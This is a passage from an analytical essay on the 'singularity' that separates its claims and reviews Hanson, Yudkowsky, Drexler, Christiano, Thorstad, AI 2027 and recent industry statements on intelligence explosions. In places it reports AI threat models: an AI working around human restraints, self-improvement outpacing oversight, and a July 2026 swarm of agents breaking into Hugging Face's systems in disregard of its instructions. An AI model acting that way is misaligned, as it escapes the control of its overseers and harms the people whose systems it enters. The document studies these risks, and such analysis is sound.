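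Sandberg added two distinctions that apply to any of the meanings. A singularity might be local, with one machine or small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy advancing together. It might also happen on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. In his 1998 comment, he had doubted that a small group could get far ahead in every field, because it would lack the necessary specialists. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between a small country and the entire world economy in size.

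Muehlhauser and Salamon began their 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion by listing what they were not claiming. They would not tell detailed stories about the future. They did not assume that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would continue, that technological trends were exponential, that progress in AI would speed up on the way to human-level machines, or that the machines would be conscious. These disclaimers separate the idea of an intelligence explosion from that of accelerating change. Evidence that chips had stopped improving might persuade them that AI would arrive later, but it would not affect their account of what happens after it arrives.

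Other writers added new claims. *The singularity overview and framework* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, organised the debate around three theses, including an Explosion thesis and an Unfriendliness thesis. Unfriendliness concerns how the machines would treat people, which none of the four claims settles. The post also warned that breaking a complex topic into theses can hide important connections between them. This worry is reasonable here because Vinge and Good both presented their claims as steps in an argument.

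### Superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity

In the introduction to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays, Eden, Moor and colleagues made the most formal attempt to define "singularity". They distinguished a scenario in which software becomes superintelligent from one in which enhanced human beings do, and proposed a definition that covers both. Eden (2016) developed the definition further in *The Technological Singularity* and claimed that all careful accounts of a singularity expected by the middle of the century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity.

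Acceleration, in this definition, can apply to almost anything that grows, including intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output and the rate at which milestones occur in evolution. The definition therefore covers Kurzweil's claims as well as Good's, but it doesn't separate an intelligence explosion from accelerating change. It also doesn't specify what causes the growth, so self-improvement is again not a separate claim. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later critique by the philosopher David Thorstad, adopts a more general form of the definition, in which a hypothesis must first specify which quantity is supposed to accelerate.

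Discontinuity combines a turning point in human history, which Eden allowed to last anything from a few hours to several decades, with an event horizon, beyond which people cannot understand or foresee events. Either can occur without the other. If astronomers calculated that a large asteroid would strike the Earth in 2080, the impact would be a predictable turning point. The weather in Paris on a particular day in 2080 is unpredictable today, but it will probably not be a turning point.

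Some careful accounts also seem to lack one of the three features. Vinge's two points from 1998 leave out acceleration, and Kurzweil's 2005 definition leaves out superintelligence. Both men believed in all three, so Eden's description fits their overall views better than it fits their definitions.

The table compares the main schemes. "Assumed" means that a scheme relies on a claim without listing it separately.

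| Scheme | Superhuman intelligence | Self-improvement | Explosive speed | Unpredictability | Outside the four claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence | Absent | Verticality, from any cause | Unpredictability | Nothing |
| Hanson, 1998 | Assumed | Merged with speed | Merged with self-improvement | The goldfish comparison | Nothing |
| More, 1998 | Follows human-level AI | Absent | Rapid gains in intelligence | Old rules no longer apply | Speed of change in the world |
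| Nielsen, 1998 | Assumed | Absent | Absent | Incomprehensibility and defeatism | Dominance |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Part of the Transcension | Absent | Absent | The Wall, and part of the Transcension | Inflexion Point |
| Vinge, 1998 | His first point | Absent | A possible side effect | His second point, in a mild form | Nothing |
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | Assumed by two schools | Core claim of Intelligence Explosion | Strong claim of Intelligence Explosion | Strong claim of Event Horizon | Accelerating change |
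| Sandberg, 2010 | Emergence of superintelligence | Self-improving technology | Intelligence explosion | Prediction horizon | Five other meanings |
| Eden, 2016 | Superintelligence | Absent | Merged with accelerating change | Part of discontinuity | Historical turning point |

Every scheme includes some version of unpredictability, although Vinge's commenters attacked that claim more than any other. Six of the nine schemes leave out self-improvement. In 1998, people probably thought of it as the mechanism behind the speed and saw no reason to list it separately. At the time, no AI systems were visibly helping to build other AI systems without setting off an explosion.

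### Setting the word aside

Some people were already dissatisfied with the word "singularity" in 1998. Peter McCluskey complained in his comment that its mathematical connotations encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect an abrupt jump, and he suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension" instead. Vinge agreed that the word's greatest weakness was that it suggested infinity. He liked "the transcendence", but noted that people sometimes associated it with religion. None of these alternatives replaced "singularity", nor did Broderick's "Spike", More's "Surge" or Chislenko's "Concept Horizon".

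Each of these proposals would have renamed the same mixture of claims, but the change that lasted was naming the claims separately. By 2010, according to Sandberg, some critics wanted to avoid the word "singularity" altogether. The Singularity Institute, which had defined the word as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

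Bostrom set the word "singularity" aside in *Superintelligence* in 2014 because, he said, people had used it in too many senses and it had gathered utopian associations unrelated to his argument. He was interested in the possibility of an intelligence explosion, and especially in machine superintelligence, so he used those terms instead. He also kept "takeoff", which he divided into slow, moderate and fast. In 1998 he had asked whether there would still have been a singularity if one of its three parts failed, a question he no longer needed to answer once he used separate names for the parts.

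## Which claims can be true without the others

Mitchell Porter's method gives sixteen combinations of true and false for the four claims, and the definitions rule out four of them. An intelligence explosion is a form of self-improvement, so the explosion claim can't be true if the self-improvement claim is false, whether or not the claims about superhuman intelligence and unpredictability are true. The other twelve involve no contradiction, but for some there is no evidence that they will ever happen.

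### Steady progress past the human level

Sandberg called his model of steady yearly gains in machine intelligence a linear takeover. If machines start at 0 and gain five points a year, while the average person scores 100 and the best person 110, machines reach the average in twenty years and match the best person only two years later. They then surpass everyone, even though their progress never accelerates and human engineers could do all the work.

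People might still experience steady progress as an explosion. Sandberg suggested that people notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it, so machines would seem to stand still for years and then improve suddenly. He quotes Vinge's answer to the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly". That answer would be as true of machines that kept gaining five points a year as of an intelligence explosion.

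Chess is the best evidence that machines can become superhuman through steady human work, at least in a specific domain. Programs were entering amateur tournaments in the late 1960s, but it took people three more decades to build Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997. This slow progress also counts against the idea that machines will cross the human range quickly. If progress in other fields takes as long, people will have plenty of warning.

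AI might surpass humans at all intellectual work without an intelligence explosion, but this is only a possibility. *The singularity overview and framework* places this view on a scale, one step below belief in an explosion. The post puts the chance of AI above the human level at about 0.75, but gives no figure for an explosion because that depends on too many unknowns, such as limits on intelligence and resources.

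AI systems already help to make better ones, as AlphaEvolve did with Gemini's training, so a machine that surpasses people at everything can no longer arise without some help from earlier machines. But that help may make little difference, and human engineers might have built such a machine almost as soon without it.

### Superhuman services without a self-improving agent

Good imagined a machine that designs a better machine, and a seed AI rewrites itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) thought AI research would improve AI without either kind of machine. He assumed that AI can gradually automate and speed up every human task, which would include the parts of AI research that people still do.

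He expected this to produce a growing collection of AI services, including services that develop new ones. One of his examples is a superhuman translator. It might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its job ends once it has translated a text. Its developers would gain nothing by enabling it to redesign itself.

Drexler's argument relies on a distinction between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence. They can release a system that no longer learns, collect data from all the copies in use and train the next version elsewhere. A developer of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day, far more than one car could cover.

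Drexler kept most of Good's argument. He expected AI services to reach a superhuman level and speed up AI research, and he thought an intelligence explosion might follow, at a pace with "no obvious limits". He rejected only the single agent that transforms itself, which he considered harder to build than separate tools and no more useful. A proof that no program can successfully rewrite itself would rule out a seed AI, but it would not affect the claims that AI can improve AI and that progress could become explosive.

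Drexler also thought that people could readily control this fast improvement, because they could guide and monitor basic research from outside and manage each application carefully before using it. That is harder to accept, because if research produced a hundred new services a day, checking them would become the slowest step, and a company that skipped it would gain an advantage over its rivals. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, called the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions.

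Current AI partly fits Drexler's description. Companies still release finished versions of their models and train the next ones separately. But a single language model now translates, writes code and makes plans, jobs that could have gone to separate services. Drexler presented his model partly as a description and partly as a recommendation, which developers can ignore.

### An economy of copied minds

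An economy could grow extremely fast without any mind better than a human one if people could copy human minds. Robin Hanson made this case in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). Engineers would scan a human brain in detail and run a model of it on a computer, and this emulation could do any mental work the original person could. Hanson guessed that the first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, its first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

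Hanson gave three reasons why growth would speed up. Factories can make machine workers much faster than parents and schools can raise human ones. The price of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so workers that run on computers would keep getting cheaper. A faster-growing economy would also use more computers and spend more on improving them. He noted that his forecast did not depend on how quickly the machines became more intelligent.

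He based his estimate of the speed on past growth rates. By his figures, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and every 900 years among farmers, and the industrial economy doubles every 15 years. Growth therefore became about 250 times as fast with farming and 60 times as fast again with industry. After another change of that size, he wrote, the economy would double every week to every month.

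That range of a week to a month doesn't follow from his figures, since 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is three months. It fits better with an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which Sandberg reports from Hanson's earlier work. Two past transitions are also weak evidence about a third, Hanson admitted that estimates become more speculative the further back they go, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

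Hanson's economy would not be an intelligence explosion as defined here. Each of his eras has a roughly steady doubling time, so growth would jump to a faster exponential rate and then stay there. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that Hanson's earlier model of such an economy left out minds smarter than existing people, and the question of whether such minds could invent still smarter ones. Hanson's account does involve some self-improvement, since emulated engineers could help design the computers they run on, but much of the extra growth would come from having more workers.

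Hanson didn't consider this world unpredictable either. He expected the owners of land and machine businesses to grow richer about as fast as the economy grew. He also expected firms to train a few emulations intensively and copy the best ones. He thought some emulations might have bodies a few millimetres tall, and that billions of them might live in the space of one skyscraper. Many of these forecasts may be wrong, but they are specific enough for other economists to criticise.

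### Spare hardware and one missing idea

AI could also advance in a sudden jump without machines improving machines. Suppose computers become powerful enough to run a human-level AI before anyone knows how to write the software. Chips keep improving while researchers work on the problem, so by the time they solve it, they have much more computing power than one such AI needs. This surplus is usually called a hardware overhang. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the software comes twenty years after the hardware, the money that would once have paid for one AI will pay for about a thousand.

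In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg described an argument he had made with Carl Shulman about how the obstacle to human-level AI affects the speed of a singularity. If the obstacle is hardware, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its builders can afford, so any intelligence explosion can at first go only as fast as chips improve. AI held back by software will arrive later but more abruptly. It is therefore hard to argue for a singularity that is both late and smooth. Sandberg thought software might well be the obstacle, because a billionfold increase in hardware capacity since 1970 had not produced a comparable increase in machine intelligence.

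One abrupt scenario ends in an intelligence explosion, but its jump from one AI to a thousand requires only copying. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) describes another version, in which a single theoretical breakthrough that costs almost nothing to implement suddenly makes existing systems far more capable. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvements by human engineers may produce large enough leaps in capability before self-improvement can.

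There is little evidence for such jumps. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sudden large and broad improvements in algorithms are rare but not impossible, and developers may need to adapt a new method to their hardware and existing systems before it helps much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) warns that ideas that help mainly at large scale are hard to identify early. Such an idea might seem to bring a sudden improvement when first tried at full scale, but that trial would be expensive. However, a company could run a much better system without having idle hardware by switching chips from its existing services.

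### A market and an atomic pile

Unpredictability doesn't require AI, or even rapid change. Sandberg describes a model published in 2006 by Hamacher, a critic of the growth models of Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil. In models of this type, producers base their supply on the current price, and that supply determines the next price. Depending on the shapes of the supply and demand curves, the price may settle, cycle or become chaotic.

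In a chaotic market, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every season, an initial error of 0.1% exceeds 100% after ten seasons. Measuring the market ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by only three or four seasons. Real prices are hard to forecast, but that alone doesn't show that chaos is the reason.

A runaway process can also be predictable. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that the physicist Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Fermi had calculated that the chain reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. The team added the 57th layer with neutron-absorbing rods in place, then slowly pulled one out. Before the last pull, Fermi announced that the neutron level would climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes until the team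 shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, long enough for 14 doublings, an increase of about 16,000 times.

Yudkowsky calculated that a pile with slightly different neutron behaviour would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could have used his theory to predict that too, so speed alone didn't make the process unpredictable. But someone who had only extended the earlier readings, which levelled off after each pull, would have been badly wrong.

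The other three claims could be true without unpredictability. If researchers understood machine minds as well as Fermi understood neutrons, they might predict when an intelligence explosion would start and what it would lead to. Yudkowsky wrote that they had no such understanding. He added that an AI, unlike the uranium in Fermi's reactor, might work around whatever people used to restrain it.

| Case | Superhuman intelligence | Self-improvement | Explosive speed | Unpredictability | Possible only, or also evidence? |
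|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's linear takeover | Yes | Not needed | No | Left open | Evidence from chess; for all intellectual work, possible only |
| Drexler's services | Yes | Yes, across many systems | Possible | Not claimed | Some evidence that separate tools improve AI; none of superhuman services in every field |
| Hanson's copied minds | Not needed | Some | No, a jump to a faster steady rate | No | Weak evidence from two past transitions; no human brain emulation exists |
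| Spare hardware and a missing idea | Yes, at least in numbers | Not needed | No, a single jump | Left open | Possible; weak evidence, since large sudden advances are rare |
| AlphaEvolve | No | Yes | No | No | It has happened |
| Hamacher's market | No | No | No | Yes | Evidence that prices are hard to forecast |
| A well-understood intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Possible only |

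### How the claims support one another

Although each claim can be true without the next, the truth of one can make the next more likely. A company with an AI that outperforms its best researchers has an obvious reason to use it to build the next AI. Superhuman ability in AI research would therefore make a closed loop much more likely, with AI systems carrying out every step of making their successors.

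Still, the company might not use the AI this way. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. They point out that people could keep their jobs even then, because new technology spreads slowly or regulations require human workers. An AI that did slightly better research than a person but cost a hundred times as much to run might also never be used beyond demonstrations.

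Yudkowsky described a more discouraging possibility, which he called an intelligence fizzle. Engineers build an AI as capable as John von Neumann, but it does less interesting work than he did because earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries. The return on its work grows only with the logarithm of the effort, so the AI can reinvest its gains, but doing so has almost no effect. On an arbitrary scale, 1,000 units of effort produce a gain of 6.908, and reinvesting that gain raises the total return to only 6.915.

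Self-improvement makes acceleration more likely because it adds to the returns exponent (φ), which Cunningham and colleagues express as the sum of two parts. The first part measures how existing algorithms affect the discovery of new ones when the amount of research labour stays fixed, and it is well below 1 in traditional industries. The second part measures the feedback from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to research. Progress accelerates by itself only if the sum is above 1.

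If AI makes any useful contribution to research, the feedback part is positive and the total rises. If existing algorithms contribute 0.2, feedback of 0.5 raises the total to 0.7, so progress is faster than it would be without feedback but still slower than exponential. With feedback of 0.9, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates by itself. In either case, an AI company could truthfully report that AI was improving AI.

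Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers it plausible that better software alone could sustain an explosion. Even then, more capable AI might not arrive at the same pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates what improved software could do from what companies have the chips and electricity to run. In its illustration, computing capacity grows by about 25% a year, so if the next level of AI needed a hundred times as much computing and there was no spare capacity, building it would take roughly twenty years.

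Self-improvement can also start slowly and accelerate later, which is why Paul Christiano can predict a slow takeoff and still think an intelligence explosion is very likely.

### An illustrative calculation

The following chances are made up to show how the claims combine, and are not a forecast. Suppose the chance of superhuman AI is 0.8. If it arrives, the chance of a closed loop is 0.7. If both happen, the chance of an intelligence explosion is 0.4. The chance of all three is then

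0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224, or about 0.22.

Someone who raises the chance of superhuman AI from 0.8 to 0.95 should raise the chance of all three claims only to 0.27. Even complete certainty about superhuman AI would give only 0.28. Raising the chance of an explosion by the same amount, from 0.4 to 0.55, would give 0.31. Impressive test scores are therefore a poor reason to become much more confident in an explosion if they provide no evidence about the self-improvement loop.

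But one piece of evidence can affect several of the chances, so it would be a mistake to update only the first. If the new AI systems were superhuman at AI research in particular, the chance of a closed loop should rise too. With 0.95 for superhuman AI and 0.9 for the loop, the result is 0.34.

Multiplying probabilities along a single path can also understate the chance of sudden change, because other paths may lead to it. On the original numbers, the chance that superhuman AI arrives without an intelligence explosion is 0.8 − 0.224 = 0.576. Suppose that in a quarter of those cases, finding a missing idea when spare hardware is available causes a sudden jump. That adds 0.144, so the total chance of sudden change is 0.368.

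If a critic proved an intelligence explosion impossible, the chance of sudden change would fall only to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The two routes are not fully independent, because the spare chips that allow a sudden jump would also help a closed loop run faster.

Some routes to rapid change may not be sudden. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI research effort, measured by the computing power available to train and run AI systems and the efficiency of their training, is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort, with or without a feedback loop in software. Hanson's economy of copied minds is another route, and it could happen in some cases where superhuman AI never arrives.

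## What the separation changes in arguments about takeoff

In the best-known dispute about takeoff, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed about much of what outsiders thought they were arguing about. They debated the future of AI in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" was their word for generally intelligent AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they debated the matter again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to it in 2014.

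Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machines to take over most intellectual work, and both expected fast change. Hanson thought an economy of copied minds might double every month. They disagreed about whether one project could use self-improvement to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a single team might build an AI that rewrote itself and rose from modest ability to far above the human level in weeks or hours, before anyone else could catch up. Hanson thought improvements would come from many places and spread through trade, copying and hiring, so the leader would never be very far ahead.

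Hanson made his case with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for making better tools, keeps them to itself, and tells investors that it will soon outgrow the whole economy. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his own team build better ones. The team invented the mouse and did pioneering work on hypertext, but it didn't take over the computer industry. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not improved the brains of the people using them, so each gain did very little to help produce the next.

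Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky denied that Engelbart's team had improved its own tools. They disagreed about how strong such a loop of self-improvement could become and how much of what it produced would spread to others. Hanson thought a capable mind depends mostly on a huge stock of knowledge, which no single team could assemble without trading with others. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into design mattered more, and that what one AI had learned would be hard to transfer to an AI built differently.

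The history of AI since then supports Hanson's argument about leakage. Several companies have models of similar ability, and new methods have spread between them within months. But people were still doing most of the research, so this is weaker evidence about a company whose AI does all the research and that keeps its discoveries secret.

Whether takeoff is local or global is a separate question from the four claims. Both sides of the debate assumed superhuman intelligence, or at least machines as capable as people, and neither side's argument depended on unpredictability. Someone who cites Hanson's side as a case against superhuman machines or rapid growth has misread him.

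### An explosion that counts as slow

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed using economic output to define a slow takeoff. In his definition, quoted by AI Impacts, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

World output now grows at about 3% a year and takes over twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, faster than any large economy has sustained. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is therefore slow only by comparison. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries and moderate if it lasted months or years, so he would probably have called Christiano's takeoff moderate.

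An intelligence explosion can pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Suppose world output follows a curve like von Foerster's for population, which reaches infinity in some year T. Output then doubles each time the years remaining halve. It completes a four-year doubling between eight and four years before T, and the first one-year doubling begins two years before T. This curve has a returns exponent (φ) of 2, and any curve in the same family with an exponent above 1 and up to 3 would also count as a slow takeoff. Christiano can therefore expect self-reinforcing growth to become explosive and still deny that it will do so without warning.

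A takeoff could also count as fast without any mind becoming more intelligent than a person. If copied minds took the economy from doubling every 15 years to every month within a year or so, the takeoff could fail Christiano's test and count as fast, because his definition doesn't depend on what causes the growth.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks somebody will build very powerful AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI. The weaker systems might not double output in a year, but they could raise annual growth to 50%, and he thinks the gap between the two stages would probably last for years. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he says that he and his opponents disagree mostly about what happens before powerful AI arrives. He believes weaker systems will have radically transformed the world by then.

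This argument depends on weaker systems being useful and on people using them. Regulation, distrust or slow-moving companies could keep them out of most of the economy, and AI would then barely affect output until something much stronger arrived. Output would also give little warning if the danger came early. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he mainly expected growth to continue at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. On that view, neither the four-year doubling nor a year of enormous growth would appear in the statistics.

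### A leap without a loop

In 2008 Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeoff relied heavily on self-improvement. He later came to think that ordinary work by human engineers might produce a large enough leap before self-improvement began. One of his examples was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It reached a superhuman level in three days without redesigning its own learning method.

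The change matters to his critics. A proof that the returns exponent is below 1 would have seriously weakened his 2008 argument, but it would barely affect the later one. Toby Ord's result about generation times, the minimum time needed to complete a feedback loop, doesn't affect the later argument either, because a single leap involves no feedback loop.

The later argument needs a reason why a small change in design would bring a large change in ability. Yudkowsky's favourite example is human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, but only humans have been to the Moon. Christiano answered that natural selection never selected for spaceflight, or even for much of the culture that made it possible. An ability that nobody is aiming for can appear suddenly when some other trait crosses a threshold. AI companies constantly aim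 for useful abilities, so they would probably find a crude, unreliable version first.

Christiano's answer is persuasive for abilities that companies can measure and sell, and weaker for any that they don't think to test.

### Thorstad's case against accelerating growth

The philosopher David Thorstad published the most systematic recent critique, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, in 2024. He describes a singularity hypothesis as having three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this will bring a discontinuity in human history. He attacks the version in which the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. In that version, the agents learn to improve themselves, their intelligence grows faster and faster for a sustained period, and they become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

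He gives five reasons to doubt that growth will be so fast:

- Sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones.
- Progress on most parts of a problem doesn't help much if one part stays slow.
- Physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the supply of energy, eventually stop any such process.
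- Exponential growth in computing power has so far brought much slower growth in what computers can do.

He supports the last of these with research on tasks such as chess, where ratings rose roughly in a straight line while computing power rose exponentially. This evidence is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. Under the Elo formula, every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether returns are sublinear depends on whether ratings or odds are the right measure of intelligence, which the chess results can't show.

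Thorstad has a stronger argument against Bostrom. Bostrom suggested that if a system's ability doubles every 18 months under constant effort, its recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it) must be falling in inverse proportion to ability. Once the system supplied the effort itself, growth would be proportional to ability squared, which means a φ of 2. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad objects that the 18-month figure doesn't fit the history of AI. Hardware improved at roughly that rate, but fifty years of such improvement brought diminishing gains in intelligence, which suggests that recalcitrance was rising.

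Some readers replied that diminishing returns don't prevent explosive growth. In economists' models, growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the supply of researchers grows fast enough to compensate. Thorstad says he never offered diminishing returns as decisive. Defenders can assume stronger growth to offset them, but they then need some evidence for that assumption. Estimates of the returns to AI research now provide a little of that evidence, with very wide margins of error.

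Critics also complained, with some justification, that he treats a sudden takeoff and a slower, Christiano-style one as the same thing. A physical limit far above the human level, for instance, would eventually stop an explosion but wouldn't keep it from starting. Chan and colleagues claim only that years of AI progress might fit into months, which could happen well below any limit set by atoms.

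Thorstad's five reasons are all about the growth of intelligence, and they don't count against the claim of superhuman intelligence. In Sandberg's linear takeover, machines gain five points a year until they pass the best human. This needs no extraordinary acceleration and is consistent with ideas getting harder to find, provided that people keep adding researchers. Even if Thorstad is right on every point, machines could still surpass people at everything, somewhat later.

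### AI 2027 as a chain

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, takes the opposite side in unusual detail. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. The story is based on a forecast with four milestones, each with a multiplier for how much faster research on algorithms goes than with human researchers alone. With a multiplier of 5, one month brings five months' worth of progress.

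| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best engineer in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the intellectual work of the best AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far better than the best person | November 2027 | 250 |
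| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task far better than the best person | December 2027 | 2,000 |

The forecast bases its dates on estimates of how long the work would take people without AI help. It puts the gap between a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligent one at about 19 years of human work. That would take nine months at 25 times the normal speed and four weeks at 250 times. Because the speed increases along the way, the forecast is a little over three months.

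The argument can fail at different steps. The milestones are claims about superhuman intelligence, and all but the last concern only AI research. The multipliers are claims about self-improvement. Explosive speed results from the two together. If the milestones are attainable but a shortage of chips for experiments holds the multiplier at 2, those 19 years of work would take nine and a half, and superintelligence would arrive after a long period of steady progress.

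Much of the scenario therefore depends on numbers that nobody has been able to observe. A multiplier of 250 is a judgement about what a kind of researcher that doesn't exist would achieve with a given stock of chips. The scenario doesn't use the claim of unpredictability, and there would have been little reason to write it if the strong form of that claim were accepted. It has two endings, one in which the company races ahead and one in which it slows down.

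In December 2025 the authors published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier one had. The main reason was that they now expected weaker early feedback, with AI speeding up research less before coding was fully automated. They still expected superintelligence.

In November 2026, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. *AI 2027* has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so METR's figure falls between the two. The comparison is loose because the scenario's multiplier counts only better algorithms. The finding is also little evidence about the scenario's later steps, where nearly all of the acceleration takes place.

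### Three loops and three kinds of explosion

*AI 2027* is mainly about software, but *Three types of intelligence explosion*, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025, describes three feedback loops: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and help to build and run the factories that make chips.

A software explosion uses only better software, running on existing chips. An "AI-technology" explosion adds better chip designs. A "full-stack" explosion also adds the production of more chips, which involves mines, power stations and construction firms. The wider loops start more slowly because each round takes longer. A company can use improved software almost at once, but a new chip must be manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build.

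Under this division, some objections to an intelligence explosion are much narrower than they seem. If AI researchers can't make progress without ever more chips for experiments, a software explosion stalls, but a full-stack explosion could still happen because it includes making more chips. If progress gets harder over time, all three kinds could stall, though the wider feedback loops have more ways to compensate.

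The kind of explosion also affects who would hold power. The authors think a software explosion would probably come first in the United States and concentrate power in the owners of chips and algorithms. An explosion that relied on chip technology would involve countries in the semiconductor supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion might depend heavily on China and the Gulf states, which have a strong industrial base and looser rules, and would spread power more widely.

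This partly settles the 2008 debate by showing that Yudkowsky and Hanson had different processes in mind. Yudkowsky's lone project looks like an extreme software explosion, in which one group needs very little from outside. Hanson's argument about trade applies best to a full-stack explosion, since no company can mine its own copper and make its own chips. Which of them turns out to be closer may depend on how much AI can improve through software alone.

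*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also treats a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" as stages distinct from the growth of AI ability. Max More had asked for a similar distinction in 1998, when he doubted that the world would change as fast as the minds in it.

### What company leaders and researchers assert

By 2025 the heads of AI companies were making takeoff arguments in public. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened his June essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and added that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence.

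The rest of the essay is milder. Altman described tools that help scientists do AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said that this was not the same as an AI updating its own code without people. He wrote that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". This describes accelerating change, close to Kurzweil's version, and ordinary exponential growth would fit it. He also wondered what would happen if a decade of research took a year or a month. That would be a completely different kind of change, but he raised it only as a hypothetical.

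Altman's event horizon has little to do with unpredictability, because he went on to predict systems with novel insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027. He also said that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. The metaphor does fit that continuity, since a traveller who crosses a real event horizon notices nothing unusual.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief scientist, combined the claims in an interview with the *Guardian* in December 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Anthropic co-founder warns AI could design its own successor by 2030*, he said AI might begin to improve itself between 2027 and 2030. He said that if a system as intelligent as a person built a significantly more intelligent one, and that one did the same, the process could soon outpace human oversight and its outcomes would be impossible to predict. This is Good's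 argument followed by Vinge's conclusion. Kaplan hedged the beginning of the chain with "could", but he left the same gap that Good left in 1965, between building one smarter successor and building a rapid series of them.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote in September that since roughly that summer AI had been "advancing drastically faster", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He said that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry and that, left unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI systems. He describes the self-improvement and the acceleration as already happening, and only the loss of control as a possibility. But it is hard to tell a lasting acceleration from a single step up after only a few months, and METR's later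 figure of nearly twice the speed is compatible with either.

Amodei's other reason for slowing down depends on neither claim. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Amodei thought that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Such a swarm wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people, and human engineers could have made every improvement in it, so most of this concern would remain even if self-improvement always stalled.

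The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues carries more authority than any of these essays because its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. It is also the most careful about how confident it is in each claim. The authors state as fact that AI now carries out major parts of AI research. They expect much more automation within a few years and think even full automation in that time should be taken seriously. They say only that preliminary and sometimes mixed evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible.

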